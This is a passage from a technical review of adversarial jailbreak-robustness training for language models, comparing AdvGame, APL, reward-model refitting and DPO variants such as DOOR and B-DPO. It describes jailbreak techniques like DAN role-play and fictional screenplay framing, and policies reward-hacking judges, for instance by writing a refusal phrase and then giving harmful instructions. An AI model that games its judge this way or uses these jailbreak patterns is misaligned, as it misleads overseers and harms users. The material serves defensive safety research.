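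Paulus and colleagues don't explain the DAN result. They attribute the Llama defender's over-refusal to an attacker that covered too few kinds of prompt, and the same explanation would fit here. If the attacker never wrote long role-play prompts like DAN, the defender wouldn't have trained on them. On Qwen, whose attacker was stronger, the DAN rate fell from 36.3% to 10.3%. Training on numerical rewards (GRPO) instead of pairs lowered it to 0.3% on Llama but greatly increased over-refusal, so a model trained through the game can resist these prompts.

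### How much the trained attacker contributes

Two ablations on Qwen2.5-7B separate the parts of AdvGame. In the first, the attacker learned to write prompts in the required format but not to jailbreak the defender. In the second, Paulus and colleagues removed weight averaging. The full method samples prompts and responses from a moving average of each model's weights, which it updates after every step:

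average ← (1 − γ) · average + γ · current weights

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| No weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker helped, but much less than one might expect. With a fixed attacker, the defender still achieved nearly all of the improvement on HarmBench and 87% of it on WildJailbreak. The 0.4-point difference on HarmBench could easily be chance, but the difference on WildJailbreak is probably real. A fixed attacker is still instructed to be creative and writes new rewrites throughout training, so the defender sees a wide range of attacks either way.

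In APL's ablation, by contrast, training against a fixed attacker gave only about half of the full method's improvement on direct requests and GCG. The difference may be due to the quality of the untrained attackers. AdvGame's attacker starts with a detailed red-teaming instruction and reasons before it writes, while APL's has a one-line instruction and mostly restates the message. AdvGame's defender also trains on its own judged responses, which could improve its safety even when the attacks are weak. No AdvGame run omits the attacker, so the results don't show how much of the improvement would come from online preference training on plain requests.

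Weight averaging had a far larger effect than training the attacker. Without it, the WildJailbreak rate was 49.5%, closer to the original model's than to the full method's. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model sampling from its latest weights overfits to recent changes. The full method also returns the averaged weights as the finished model, so some of the benefit may come from that rather than from steadier training. The paper sets γ to 0.95 and calls it a decay rate, which would normally mean keeping 95% of the old average at each step. But the printed formula keeps only 5%, which would leave the average almost identical to the current model. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which version was used.

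The main reason to train an attacker is to prepare the defender for attacks that adapt to it, but all three test sets in these ablations are fixed. Paulus and colleagues report no results for the fixed-attacker version under PAIR, TAP or GCG. In APL's ablation, training the attacker lowered GCG's success rate on Mistral from 55.00% to 41.25% but made no difference on Llama-3-8B.

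## Reward models and judges under adversarial responses

AdvGame needs a judge to decide which response the defender should learn from, and APL needs a score to decide which attacks to train on. Errors in either matter more in training than in ordinary evaluation, because training moves the model towards whatever the judge or score overrates.

### Harmful answers and overrated answers

In work on reward models, an "adversarial response" can be a harmful answer obtained by a jailbreak, or a poor answer that receives a high reward. Suppose a user hides a request for a poison recipe in a screenplay, and the policy (the model that writes the responses) writes a scene that contains the recipe. If the reward model gives the scene a low score, the reward model is working properly and the fault is in the policy.

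Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps, and the policy gives a friendly, neatly formatted answer with the wrong number of days. If the reward model gives this answer a top score, the fault is in the reward model, even though the prompt is not adversarial. Reward hacking occurs when training makes the policy exploit such faults.

One response can involve both faults. The screenplay might open with a warning about poisons, and the reward model might score the whole scene highly because of the warning. Further training would then make the jailbreak work more often.

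A policy can easily exploit a judge that rewards any refusal by refusing everything, including a harmless question about rice. If the judge only looks for a refusal phrase, the policy can also write "I can't help with that" and then give the harmful instructions.

Even rare reward model errors can dominate training, because the RLHF optimum reweights each response by exp(r/β). Suppose a reward model scores every response to a prompt equally except for one type of bad response, which it overrates by 1. The original policy produces this type once in 10,000 samples. At β = 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the optimal policy produces it 69% of the time. Checking the reward model on 1,000 ordinary responses would probably have missed the error.

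When a judge prefers the bad response in a DPO pair, it labels that response as chosen. A fixed dataset contains a fixed number of these mistakes, but in online training each one makes the policy more likely to produce similar responses, which the judge can then mislabel again.

### Refitting the reward model on attacked responses

Early RLHF datasets already included comparisons of responses to harmful requests. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues released in 2022, has 42,537 training prompts with two responses each. A reward model trained once on such data is trained only on the responses of older models. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) describes how, after a few updates, the policy's responses no longer resemble the ones people compared, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Jailbreaks probably make this worse, since they are designed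 to produce unusual responses.

The remedy is to train the reward model on the policy's current responses under attack, in a loop:

1. Hold the policy fixed, run a jailbreak on each harmful request, and sample several responses to the attacked prompt x′.
2. Have people or a trusted judge rank the responses, with the original request in view.
3. Refit the reward model by minimizing −log σ( r(x′, y⁺) − r(x′, y⁻) ) on the new pairs, together with the same loss on older pairs so that it retains ordinary preferences.
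4. Continue training the policy against the refitted reward model, with the usual KL penalty, then attack it again.

In the screenplay example, suppose the reward model at first gives the scene with the recipe a score of 3 and a harmless scene a score of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the harmless scene has a 12% chance of being preferred, and the loss on this pair is 2.13. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would shift its preference by 20 units of log-probability towards the recipe. If refitting changes the scores to −1 for the recipe scene and 2 for the harmless one, the harmless scene's chance rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. The optimal policy would then shift by 30 units towards the harmless scene.

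The labels have to come from something more reliable than the reward model being refitted, because a model trained on its own labels relearns its mistakes. As with mined pairs, the new data need harmless prompts that resemble the jailbreaks, or the reward model may learn to favour refusals whenever a prompt contains a screenplay. The scorer doesn't have to read the jailbreak. AdvGame's judge, for example, assesses the responses against the original seed.

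Most published methods implement only part of the loop. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA trained a reward model on responses obtained with jailbreak templates. AdvGame samples and labels responses throughout training but doesn't update its judge. Paulus and colleagues mention *The Alignment Waltz*, a 2025 method that trains the safety judge and the defender together as collaborators.

A fixed reward model can also misdirect an attacker. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) trains both an attacker and a defender but doesn't update the reward model. The attacker is rewarded for varied prompts that lead the defender to low-scoring responses. If the reward model overrates a response such as a scene that contains a harmful recipe, the attacker earns less for finding that jailbreak, so the game trains the attacker away from some of the weaknesses the defender most needs to correct.

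### The policy against the reward model

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* does update the reward model, and makes it the policy's opponent. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Here the policy generates responses, and the reward model tries to score them below "golden" responses, which people have written or approved for the same prompts. Leaving out two constraints, the objective is

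minimize over r, maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) for y from π ] − E[ r(x, y) for y from the golden responses ]

The policy is trained to increase the average reward of its responses, while the reward model is trained to widen the gap between that average and the average reward of golden responses. Two separate constraints keep the policy close to its reference model and the reward model's predictions close to real human preferences.

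Since r has no upper limit, widening the gap directly could make training unstable. The method therefore trains the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, treating the golden response as chosen and the policy's response yˢ as rejected:

L(reward model) = −log σ( r(x, y_gold) − r(x, yˢ) ) + β₂ · L(ordinary preference pairs)

The policy and the reward model take turns, each training for one epoch while the other stays fixed. The policy's new responses need no labels, because the method assumes the golden response is better. But golden responses cost more to collect than comparisons, so there are far fewer of them. The second term needs a large enough weight to keep the reward model from overfitting to this small set.

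The assumption about labels becomes a problem as the policy improves. If the policy's responses were indistinguishable from the golden ones, no reward model could achieve an average loss below 0.69, the loss from giving both responses an equal chance of being preferred. Before that point, the reward model may learn to recognise which source a response came from instead of how good it is, as can happen in DPO when the two responses in a pair come from different models.

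Suppose this game is applied to jailbreaks, with a refusal as the golden response to each attacked prompt. The automatic label is correct when the policy gives harmful instructions, but it also marks a useful deflection as rejected, and refitting the reward model then lowers the deflection's score. A safer policy would therefore produce more wrong labels. The ordinary preference pairs counteract this only if they include deflections that people preferred to refusals.

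The paper reports improvements in helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF, using Alpaca and Llama 2 as base models. The game has no attacker that searches for jailbreaks, so these improvements are not evidence of jailbreak robustness.

### Attacking the reward model directly

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) presents Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write responses that a chosen reward model scores too highly. A second reward model helps detect responses outside the range of text on which the first is reliable. The responses found this way can then serve as rejected examples when the first reward model is retrained.

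Checking whether a reward model overrates a response requires a better measure of the response's quality. In a synthetic experiment, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* treats the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the truth. The paper uses this "gold" model to relabel a public preference dataset for training and then to determine whether attacks have succeeded. The gold model is one of three leading reward models that the paper attacks in its other experiments, so its scores are a convenient substitute for the truth and may share some of the target's errors.

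The trained attackers succeeded between 92.9% and 100% of the time. The baseline was a set of ordinary policies trained against the reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best results, which should encourage reward hacking. These policies succeeded only 1.3% to 8.3% of the time. A dedicated search therefore finds many faults that overtraining rarely exposes. This makes the search a good source of training data for reward models, but some of the faults may be so unusual that a normal policy would never exploit them.

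In these results, "attack success" means that a response fooled a reward model, not that a jailbreak obtained harmful instructions from a chatbot. A hardened reward model might help a defender, since its scores would be harder to exploit. Testing this would require training one defender with the original reward model and another with the hardened one, then running the same jailbreaks on both.

### APL with a reward model

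Wang and colleagues measured jailbreak robustness when they compared APL's internal score with a reward model. In the reward-model variant, a reward model trained on the same dataset picks the best and worst rewrites. The defender still trains with DPO on the dataset's stored responses. The reward model therefore never scores the defender's answers for training, so only the attacker can exploit it. The paper does not describe refitting the reward model on attacked responses.

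The table shows attack success rates in percent after training.

| Model | What selects the attacks | Direct requests | Zero-shot | Few-shot | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Internal score | 11.25 | 16.00 | 23.75 | 41.25 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward model | 22.50 | 23.25 | 22.50 | 48.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | Internal score | 6.25 | 11.00 | 6.25 | 13.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 7.50 | 13.00 | 10.67 | 15.00 |

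On Mistral, direct requests succeeded half as often with the internal score as with the reward model, and the internal score also did better against zero-shot and GCG attacks. The reward model's small advantage against few-shot attacks could easily be due to chance. On Llama, most of the differences were small.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the internal score removes the need for an external classifier and prevents reward hacking. Their evidence for hacking is three example prompts. In all three, the attacker trained with the reward model asks for help with a villain in a story, whereas the attacker trained with the internal score uses irony and presupposition. An attacker that repeats one frame gives the defender little practice with others, which could explain the weaker results. But the fictional frame is a common jailbreak technique, so its use doesn't show that the attacker was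 fooling the reward model. Three examples are also too few to show how often the attacker relied on it.

The comparison also favours the internal score because Wang and colleagues tuned it more. They tried several values of α and of both models' β coefficients for the internal score, but fixed both β coefficients at 0.01 for the reward-model variant. In the test on 60 prompts described earlier, the reward-model variant won on 46. The internal score won on 50 at α = 0.2 but on 39 to 45 at the other five settings, so a developer who picked α without a search could easily have done better with the reward model.

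The variant is more useful for testing whether the attacker needs training, because it used the same defender β as the run with a fixed attacker and neither run involved a search over settings. On Mistral, the trained attacker reduced the success rate of direct requests from 31.25% to 22.50%, of few-shot attacks from 37.50% to 22.50%, and of GCG from 55.00% to 48.75%. These results support training the attacker even when a reward model selects the attacks. On Llama, the trained attacker helped only against few-shot attacks.

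### Pairwise and point-wise judges

A pointwise judge scores a single response, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two. AdvGame uses pairwise judging, and Paulus and colleagues cite work by Lanchantin and colleagues, who found that language models are better at choosing between two responses than at assigning accurate scores.

In AdvGame, both the pairwise judge and the point-wise judge used in an ablation score individual responses. The pairwise judge sees both responses together and scores each from 0 to 10, while the point-wise judge scores them in separate calls. In both cases, the higher-scoring response becomes the chosen response for DPO and the other becomes the rejected one. The ablation therefore tests whether seeing both responses at once improves the labels.

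A judge may compare two responses more accurately when it sees them together, because some of its errors then affect both scores equally and cancel. Suppose two deflections deserve scores of 7 and 8, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the better deflection gets the higher score only 68% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it gets the higher score 85% of the time. Errors that depend only on the prompt don't explain the advantage, because they also cancel when the judge scores the responses separately.

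The next table shows attack success rates in percent for AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It uses the scores themselves rather than preference pairs.

| Training loss | Judge | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
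| IPO | pairwise | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| DPO | point-wise | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| GRPO | point-wise | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

Replacing the pairwise judge with a point-wise one tripled DPO's attack success rate on HarmBench, more than tripled it on WildJailbreak and doubled it on DAN. The defender's score on Arena-Hard, which tests general helpfulness, also fell from 61.3 to 56.3.

Paulus and colleagues cite DPO's lower rates than GRPO's as evidence for combining preference optimization with a pairwise judge. Most of the advantage seems to come from the judge. DPO had no consistent advantage over GRPO when both used point-wise scores. It was 0.8 points better on HarmBench, 8.5 points worse on WildJailbreak and 11 points better on DAN. Changing DPO's judge from point-wise to pairwise lowered its rates on the same benchmarks by 9.4, 22.3 and 10.4 points.

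In an additional experiment, Paulus and colleagues gave GRPO a pairwise judge and converted the comparisons back into scores. This made the defender safer but noticeably less useful, so they used the point-wise version in their main comparison. The safety gap between DPO and GRPO is therefore smaller than it appears in the main results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the GRPO version was already the safest on most tests, but it also over-refused, as mentioned earlier.

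The preference loss may still help indirectly, because DPO and IPO can learn from responses sampled from an older or averaged copy of the model. GRPO, by contrast, was safer when it sampled from the latest weights. Without weight averaging, even DPO with the pairwise judge did worse than GRPO on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Tolerance for older samples is an advantage of preference losses for training stability, but it doesn't show that pairs contain a better safety signal than scores.

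### Was it reward hacking?

Paulus and colleagues attribute the point-wise judge's poor results to reward hacking. During training, both the attacker and the defender appeared to earn higher rewards with the point-wise judge than with the pairwise one, but the defender trained with the point-wise judge did worse on independent tests. Rising rewards with falling quality are the usual sign of hacking. However, Paulus and colleagues note that the two sets of rewards came from different judges, so the higher rewards might just reflect more generous scoring.

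Noisy labels could also produce a weaker defender without any reward hacking. To distinguish these explanations, one could score the harmful answers from the final tests with the judge used in training. High scores would mean the defender had found answers the judge overrates, whereas if the judge rated them low, the training signal was too noisy to remove the harm. Paulus and colleagues don't report this test.

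The same ambiguity affects their comparison of judges of different sizes. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave higher rewards during training than a 32-billion-parameter one, and they suspect that the defender exploited the smaller judge's weaknesses.

The judge can also produce unsafe labels by following its instructions correctly. For harmful seeds, the AdvGame judge scores an answer 0 to 2 if it is unreadable, ignores the request or complies with it. A plain refusal gets 3 to 5. A "decent" deflection, which the instructions describe as informative but which may leak "minor operational details", gets 6 or 7. Only a deflection that redirects the user constructively gets 8 or more.

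This scale prevents the defender from getting the top score with a stock refusal. But if the defender's two responses are a plain refusal and an answer that leaks a small part of the recipe, the leaking answer ranks higher and training makes such answers more likely. A pairwise comparison can't correct this, because the ranking is wrong for a dangerous request. One remedy would be to check each response point-wise for any leaked detail before the comparison, and prefer the refusal whenever the other response fails the check.

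## How preference losses and refusal targets teach refusal

A judge's label indicates only which response is better. The loss function determines how training on that label changes the model's probabilities. A preference loss and a refusal target change them differently.

### The case for preference losses

The argument for preference losses is that they train on a specified harmful answer, lower its probability, and use a reference model to limit how far the trained model can change.

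A refusal loss depends only on the probability of the target refusal, so it doesn't specify which other responses should become less likely. A preference loss pairs the refusal with a harmful answer and falls when that answer becomes less likely. But each pair contains only one harmful answer, and a jailbreak succeeds if it obtains any such answer, so the defence still depends on the model generalizing from the rejected answer to others like it.

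Training with DPO or IPO usually makes the harmful answer less likely, but this isn't guaranteed, because both losses depend only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that this margin also grows when both responses become more likely and the chosen one gains more.

The reference model does not reliably keep the trained model close to it. DPO compares the trained model with the reference only on the two responses in each preference pair, so it puts no direct limit on any other response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that even the limit on the pair can disappear when the labels always prefer the same response. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained Llama-3.1 with DPO at several values of β and found that β did not predictably control how far the model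 moved from the reference. IPO limits the margin between the two responses, but both can become much less likely without changing it.

### How strongly DPO corrects a mistake

The DPO loss is −log σ(βm), where m is the margin. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference model is frozen, so the gradient is

∇L(DPO) = −β · σ(−βm) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

Training moves the weights against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the refusal y⁺ relative to that of the rejected response. The factor σ(−βm) scales the update. It is 0.5 at the start of training, approaches 0 as the margin m grows, and approaches 1 when the margin is very negative. The reference model affects the gradient only through this factor. The refusal loss has the gradient −∇ log π(y⁺ | x), which does not include the factor.

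Zhao and colleagues base two objections to DPO on this gradient. The loss falls as the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer grows, so a model can lower it by making the harmful answer less likely without making refusal likely. The updates also shrink as the margin grows, which can end learning too early.

An invented example shows both problems. On a plain harmful request, the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −20 and the harmful answer −60. After training, the values are −22 and −90. The margin is 28 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.06, but the refusal is about seven times less likely than before. The weight has also fallen to 0.057, so further training on this pair does little to correct the drop. The next table compares this weight with those for the margins of 3 and −55 from the earlier jailbreak example.

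| Prompt | Margin | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, after training | 28 | 0.057 | 0.0000008 |
| Jailbreak, attacked reference | 3 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Jailbreak, clean reference | −55 | 0.996 | 1.00 |

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so small changes to each token can produce a margin of 28. If the harmful answer has 200 tokens, making each one 13% less likely is enough, even if the refusal's probability stays the same.

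How quickly the weight fades depends on β. Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.5, where the weight falls to 0.057 at a margin of only 5.6. Some of the weakness they found in DPO may therefore come from this setting.

Refusal training also weakens, but only as the refusal becomes likely. If the model chooses among whole responses, the refusal loss pushes up the score of the refusal y⁺ with a strength of 1 − π(y⁺ | x), which is 0.9 when the refusal has a 10% chance and 0.01 when it has a 99% chance.

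### Attacked prompts restore the weight

The objection about fading may not hold when training includes a search for attacks. Once the model has a large margin on plain requests, those prompts contribute little to each update. When the search finds a jailbreak on which the model still favours the harmful answer, the weight rises again. In the table, it goes from 0.057 to 0.43 with an attacked reference and to 0.996 with a clean one, about 7 and 17 times as high. Fading on plain requests would then help, because it leaves more of each update to the prompts on which the model fails.

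This reply is an inference from the formula, not a published result. It holds only while the search keeps finding successful attacks. With an attacked reference, the weight can still become small before the model prefers the refusal. The attack also changes the strength of the update but not what the loss rewards, so the model can still reduce the loss by lowering only the harmful answer's probability.

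Training on attacked prompts doesn't by itself favor preference losses over refusal training. A successful jailbreak makes refusal unlikely, so the refusal loss also produces a strong update on those prompts. When Zhao and colleagues added the openings of harmful answers to the training prompts, DPO improved less than refusal training did.

### Where the probability goes

When an answer becomes less likely, others must become more likely. Zhao and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model in which a whole response is one option in a single softmax. A softmax turns a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities:

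π(y | x) = exp(s(y)) / (sum of exp(s) over all responses)

The sum in the denominator is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels from the DPO gradient. If the logits can move independently, each DPO step raises the refusal's logit by some amount δ, lowers the harmful answer's logit by δ and leaves every other logit alone. The log-probability of every other response then changes, for small δ, by

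δ · [ π(y⁻ | x) − π(y⁺ | x) ]

Other responses therefore gain probability when the harmful answer is more likely than the refusal, and lose probability when the harmful answer is less likely. The table shows the probabilities in percent before and after a step with δ = 1.

| Situation | Refusal | Harmful answer in the pair | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak works, before | 10 | 60 | 30 |
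| Jailbreak works, after | 34 | 28 | 38 |
| Model already refuses, before | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Model already refuses, after | 83 | 2 | 15 |

This is a problem for adversarial preference optimization because its attacks search for prompts on which the harmful answer is more likely than the refusal. The loss doesn't distinguish among the other responses that gain probability, which may be safe deflections or the same harmful instructions in different words.

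The same uncertainty affects prompts outside the training data. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a response that becomes more likely on a training prompt will probably become more likely on similar new ones. Zhao and colleagues warn that DPO has no term that penalizes responses outside the pair, and that an update can make those responses more likely if their gradients point in a similar direction. If training has moved probability from a suppressed answer to a paraphrase, a new jailbreak can obtain the paraphrase, and the attacker doesn't need the original wording.

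### Why whole sequences behave differently

In a simplified model with independent logits, a DPO step always makes the refusal more likely. In practice, refusals often lose probability. This can happen because responses share weights, so a change meant for one response can alter the probability of another.

Yuan and colleagues analyse this case. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. For a small step, with a constant C that includes the step size and the DPO weight,

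change in log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

change in log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C · ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² )

The inner product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much the two gradients overlap. If it is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. If it lies between the two squared lengths, both become more likely or both become less likely. For example, with ‖g⁺‖² = 1, ‖g⁻‖² = 4 and g⁺·g⁻ = 1.5, the refusal's log-probability changes by −0.5C and the harmful answer's by −2.5C, so the margin still grows by 2C. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which can make both responses less likely.

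In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's can leave a direction that has little to do with "No". They report similar results with IPO, so its finite target doesn't prevent displacement.

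Displacement can reverse safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, still treat displacement as a critical problem, citing a case in which Gemma-2B-it refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO.

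Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs whose two responses look similar to the model. Their measure uses the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

CHES = h⁺·h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²

A pair with a high score is likely to cause displacement. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for when a refusal's probability falls, but it uses embeddings instead of gradients. Removing high-scoring pairs preserved refusals better than adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses.

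This complicates the earlier argument for deflections that resemble the harmful answer, because such pairs may also be the most likely to cause displacement.

A whole sequence also differs from a single softmax after the first token where the two responses diverge. At every later position, each response has its own context and softmax, so the denominators no longer cancel. Inside the harmful answer, DPO lowers the probability of the next harmful token but has no term that raises the probability of a refusal at that point.

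Suppose that, partway through a harmful answer, the token in the rejected response has a probability of 1%, a different harmful continuation has 90%, and a turn towards refusal has 9%. Pushing down the rejected token raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities. After one step of size 1, the rejected token falls to 0.2%, the other harmful continuation rises to 95.6%, and the refusal falls to 4.3%, so most of the probability gained by the harmful continuation comes from the refusal.

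*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect" and finds that it gets worse as the suppressed response becomes less likely. On a plain request, the most likely alternative may well be a refusal, in which case the effect is harmless. After a successful jailbreak or a prefilled opening, the most likely alternative may be another harmful continuation. Zhao and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. After a harmful opening, their DPO-trained model assigned less probability to the words of the safe response than the original model did.

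The squeezing effect also suggests that DPO's updates can fade too slowly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that accept images, reports that DPO's weight often doesn't shrink enough to stop updates on rejected responses the model already finds unlikely. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' criticism because DPO applies the same weight to promoting the refusal and suppressing the harmful answer. That weight can be too small to establish the refusal but still large enough to keep suppressing the harmful answer.

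Some methods target displacement directly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the update when a rejected response has already become very unlikely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty behind DPO with another measure of distance. It proves that such a measure must meet a certain condition to limit displacement, but not that the condition is sufficient. Its main evaluation uses one model and one dataset.

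### DOOR separates refusal from suppression

Zhao and colleagues' own repair is Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR). It uses the same kind of data as DPO but gives the safe and harmful responses separate terms:

L(DOOR) = −log π( y⁺ | x, first k tokens of y⁻ ) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

The first term is a refusal loss applied after the start of a harmful answer. For each example, the method picks a random number k, places the first k tokens of the harmful answer after the prompt, and trains the model to continue with the refusal. This adds the missing training on how to stop partway through a harmful answer. The second term, negative preference optimization, lowers the probability of the harmful answer without comparing it with the refusal.

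Separating the terms removes the shared weight. The strength of the suppression is

2 · σ( β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

It starts at 1 and drops to 0.09 at β = 0.1 in the example where the harmful answer fell from −60 to −90. The refusal term doesn't depend on how far the harmful answer has fallen, so it keeps training the model to refuse until the refusal is likely.

The DOOR paper's analysis overstates this advantage. It gives the refusal a constant learning rate of 1, which ignores the softmax denominator. The push on the refusal's logit from the refusal term alone is actually 1 − π(y⁺). The paper's gradient also omits the factor of 2 from the suppression term. Zhao and colleagues say that DOOR also pushes all logits down slightly and that this may help on unfamiliar prompts. With the factor restored, this downward push is zero at the start of training and appears only as the harmful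 answer becomes less likely.

The token-weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more importance to the words that turn a response towards refusal. It replaces the refusal term with

sum over t of −wₜ · log π( yₜ⁺ | preceding text ), with wₜ = ( π*(yₜ⁺ | preceding text) / π₀(yₜ⁺ | preceding text) )^(1/τ)

Here π* stands for an ideally safe model, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. In practice, Zhao and colleagues use a DPO-trained model as π*. If "cannot" is 32 times as likely under that model as under the reference model, it gets a weight of 2 at their setting of τ = 5. A word that is equally likely under both models gets a weight of 1.

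Both versions add a supervised loss on ordinary conversations to preserve general ability. They had lower attack success rates than DPO in most of Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### Balanced DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a different diagnosis. They argue that a model may understand one response in a pair better than the other and overfit to it. They measure this understanding as mutual information, meaning how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the response's tokens:

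I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H is the average uncertainty (entropy) per token, computed without the prompt in the first term and with it in the second. "Comprehension" is too strong a term for this quantity, because a stock phrase that fits many harmful requests could score well even if the model did not understand the danger.

Balanced DPO (B-DPO) multiplies the two parts of the margin by different weights:

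L = −log σ( β · λ⁺ · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · λ⁻ · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

λ⁺ = 2·I(x, y⁻)^α / ( I(x, y⁺)^α + I(x, y⁻)^α ), and λ⁻ = 2 − λ⁺

A scaling factor then restores the update's overall strength to what it would be under ordinary DPO. At α = 1.5, a safe response with twice the mutual information of the harmful one gets a weight of 0.52, and the harmful one gets 1.48.

For harmful requests, the safe response tended to have the higher mutual information. B-DPO therefore often trains the model less strongly towards refusal and more strongly against the harmful answer, which is almost the opposite of what it should do according to the argument for DOOR.

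The experiments used 20,000 pairs selected from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected response to a harmful request. The table shows the percentage of safe responses, so higher is better. StrongReject is a set of plain harmful requests.

| Model | Training | StrongReject | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | none | 80.5 | 97.4 | 58 |
| Qwen2-7B | DPO | 84.0 | 93.5 | 76 |
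| Qwen2-7B | B-DPO | 92.0 | 98.6 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B | none | 47.1 | 77.0 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 70.3 | 65.3 | 72 |
| Mistral-7B | B-DPO | 73.5 | 81.8 | 80 |
| Vicuna-7B | none | 67.5 | 75.4 | 44 |
| Vicuna-7B | DPO | 78.9 | 90.5 | 56 |
| Vicuna-7B | B-DPO | 85.6 | 90.9 | 58 |

B-DPO did better than DPO in every column, but against PAIR it was ahead by two, four and one requests out of 50. The GCG prompts were made on another model from only 25 samples. Plain DPO made Qwen and Mistral less resistant to GCG than before training. Displacement could explain this, but the experiment didn't measure where the probability went.

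The ablation only partly supports the diagnosis, because the balancing weights, which correct the supposed imbalance, helped less on their own than the scaling factor, which adjusts the overall strength of the update. On Qwen, DPO scored 84.0% on StrongReject. Adding only the weights raised this to 85.3%, adding only the scaling factor raised it to 86.6%, and using both gave 92.0%.

A separate test split the pairs into two halves by the size of the imbalance. Training on the more imbalanced half produced larger margins, but training on the more balanced half gave Mistral slightly better safety scores.

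### Alignment-Weighted DPO

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before the final answer. These models sometimes gave an unsafe answer after sound reasoning, or a safe answer after faulty reasoning. Such mismatches made up about 15% of failures after supervised training on reasoned responses. Ordinary DPO gives the whole text one label, so it can reward harmful reasoning because a safe answer follows.

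Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO) calculates one DPO loss on the reasoning tokens and another on the answer tokens:

L(AW-DPO) = w₁ · L(DPO on reasoning) + w₂ · L(DPO on answer)

A judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer in both responses. If d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the chosen and rejected responses' scores on the two parts, the weights are w₁ = d₁/(d₁ + d₂) and w₂ = d₂/(d₁ + d₂). When the answers differ four times as much as the reasoning, the answer gets a weight of 0.8 and the reasoning gets 0.2. If one response has the safer reasoning and the other has the safer answer, the differences have opposite signs and the formula gives one part a negative weight. An implementation needs a rule for these pairs, which are close to the cases that motivated the method.

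The preference data started from harmful jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, and the tests disguised SORRY-Bench requests in 20 fixed ways. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Supervised reasoning, average | DPO, average | AW-DPO, average | DPO, translated requests | AW-DPO, translated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.57 | 9.11 | 3.41 | 26.41 | 4.14 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.57 | 3.78 | 0.91 | 13.36 | 1.68 |
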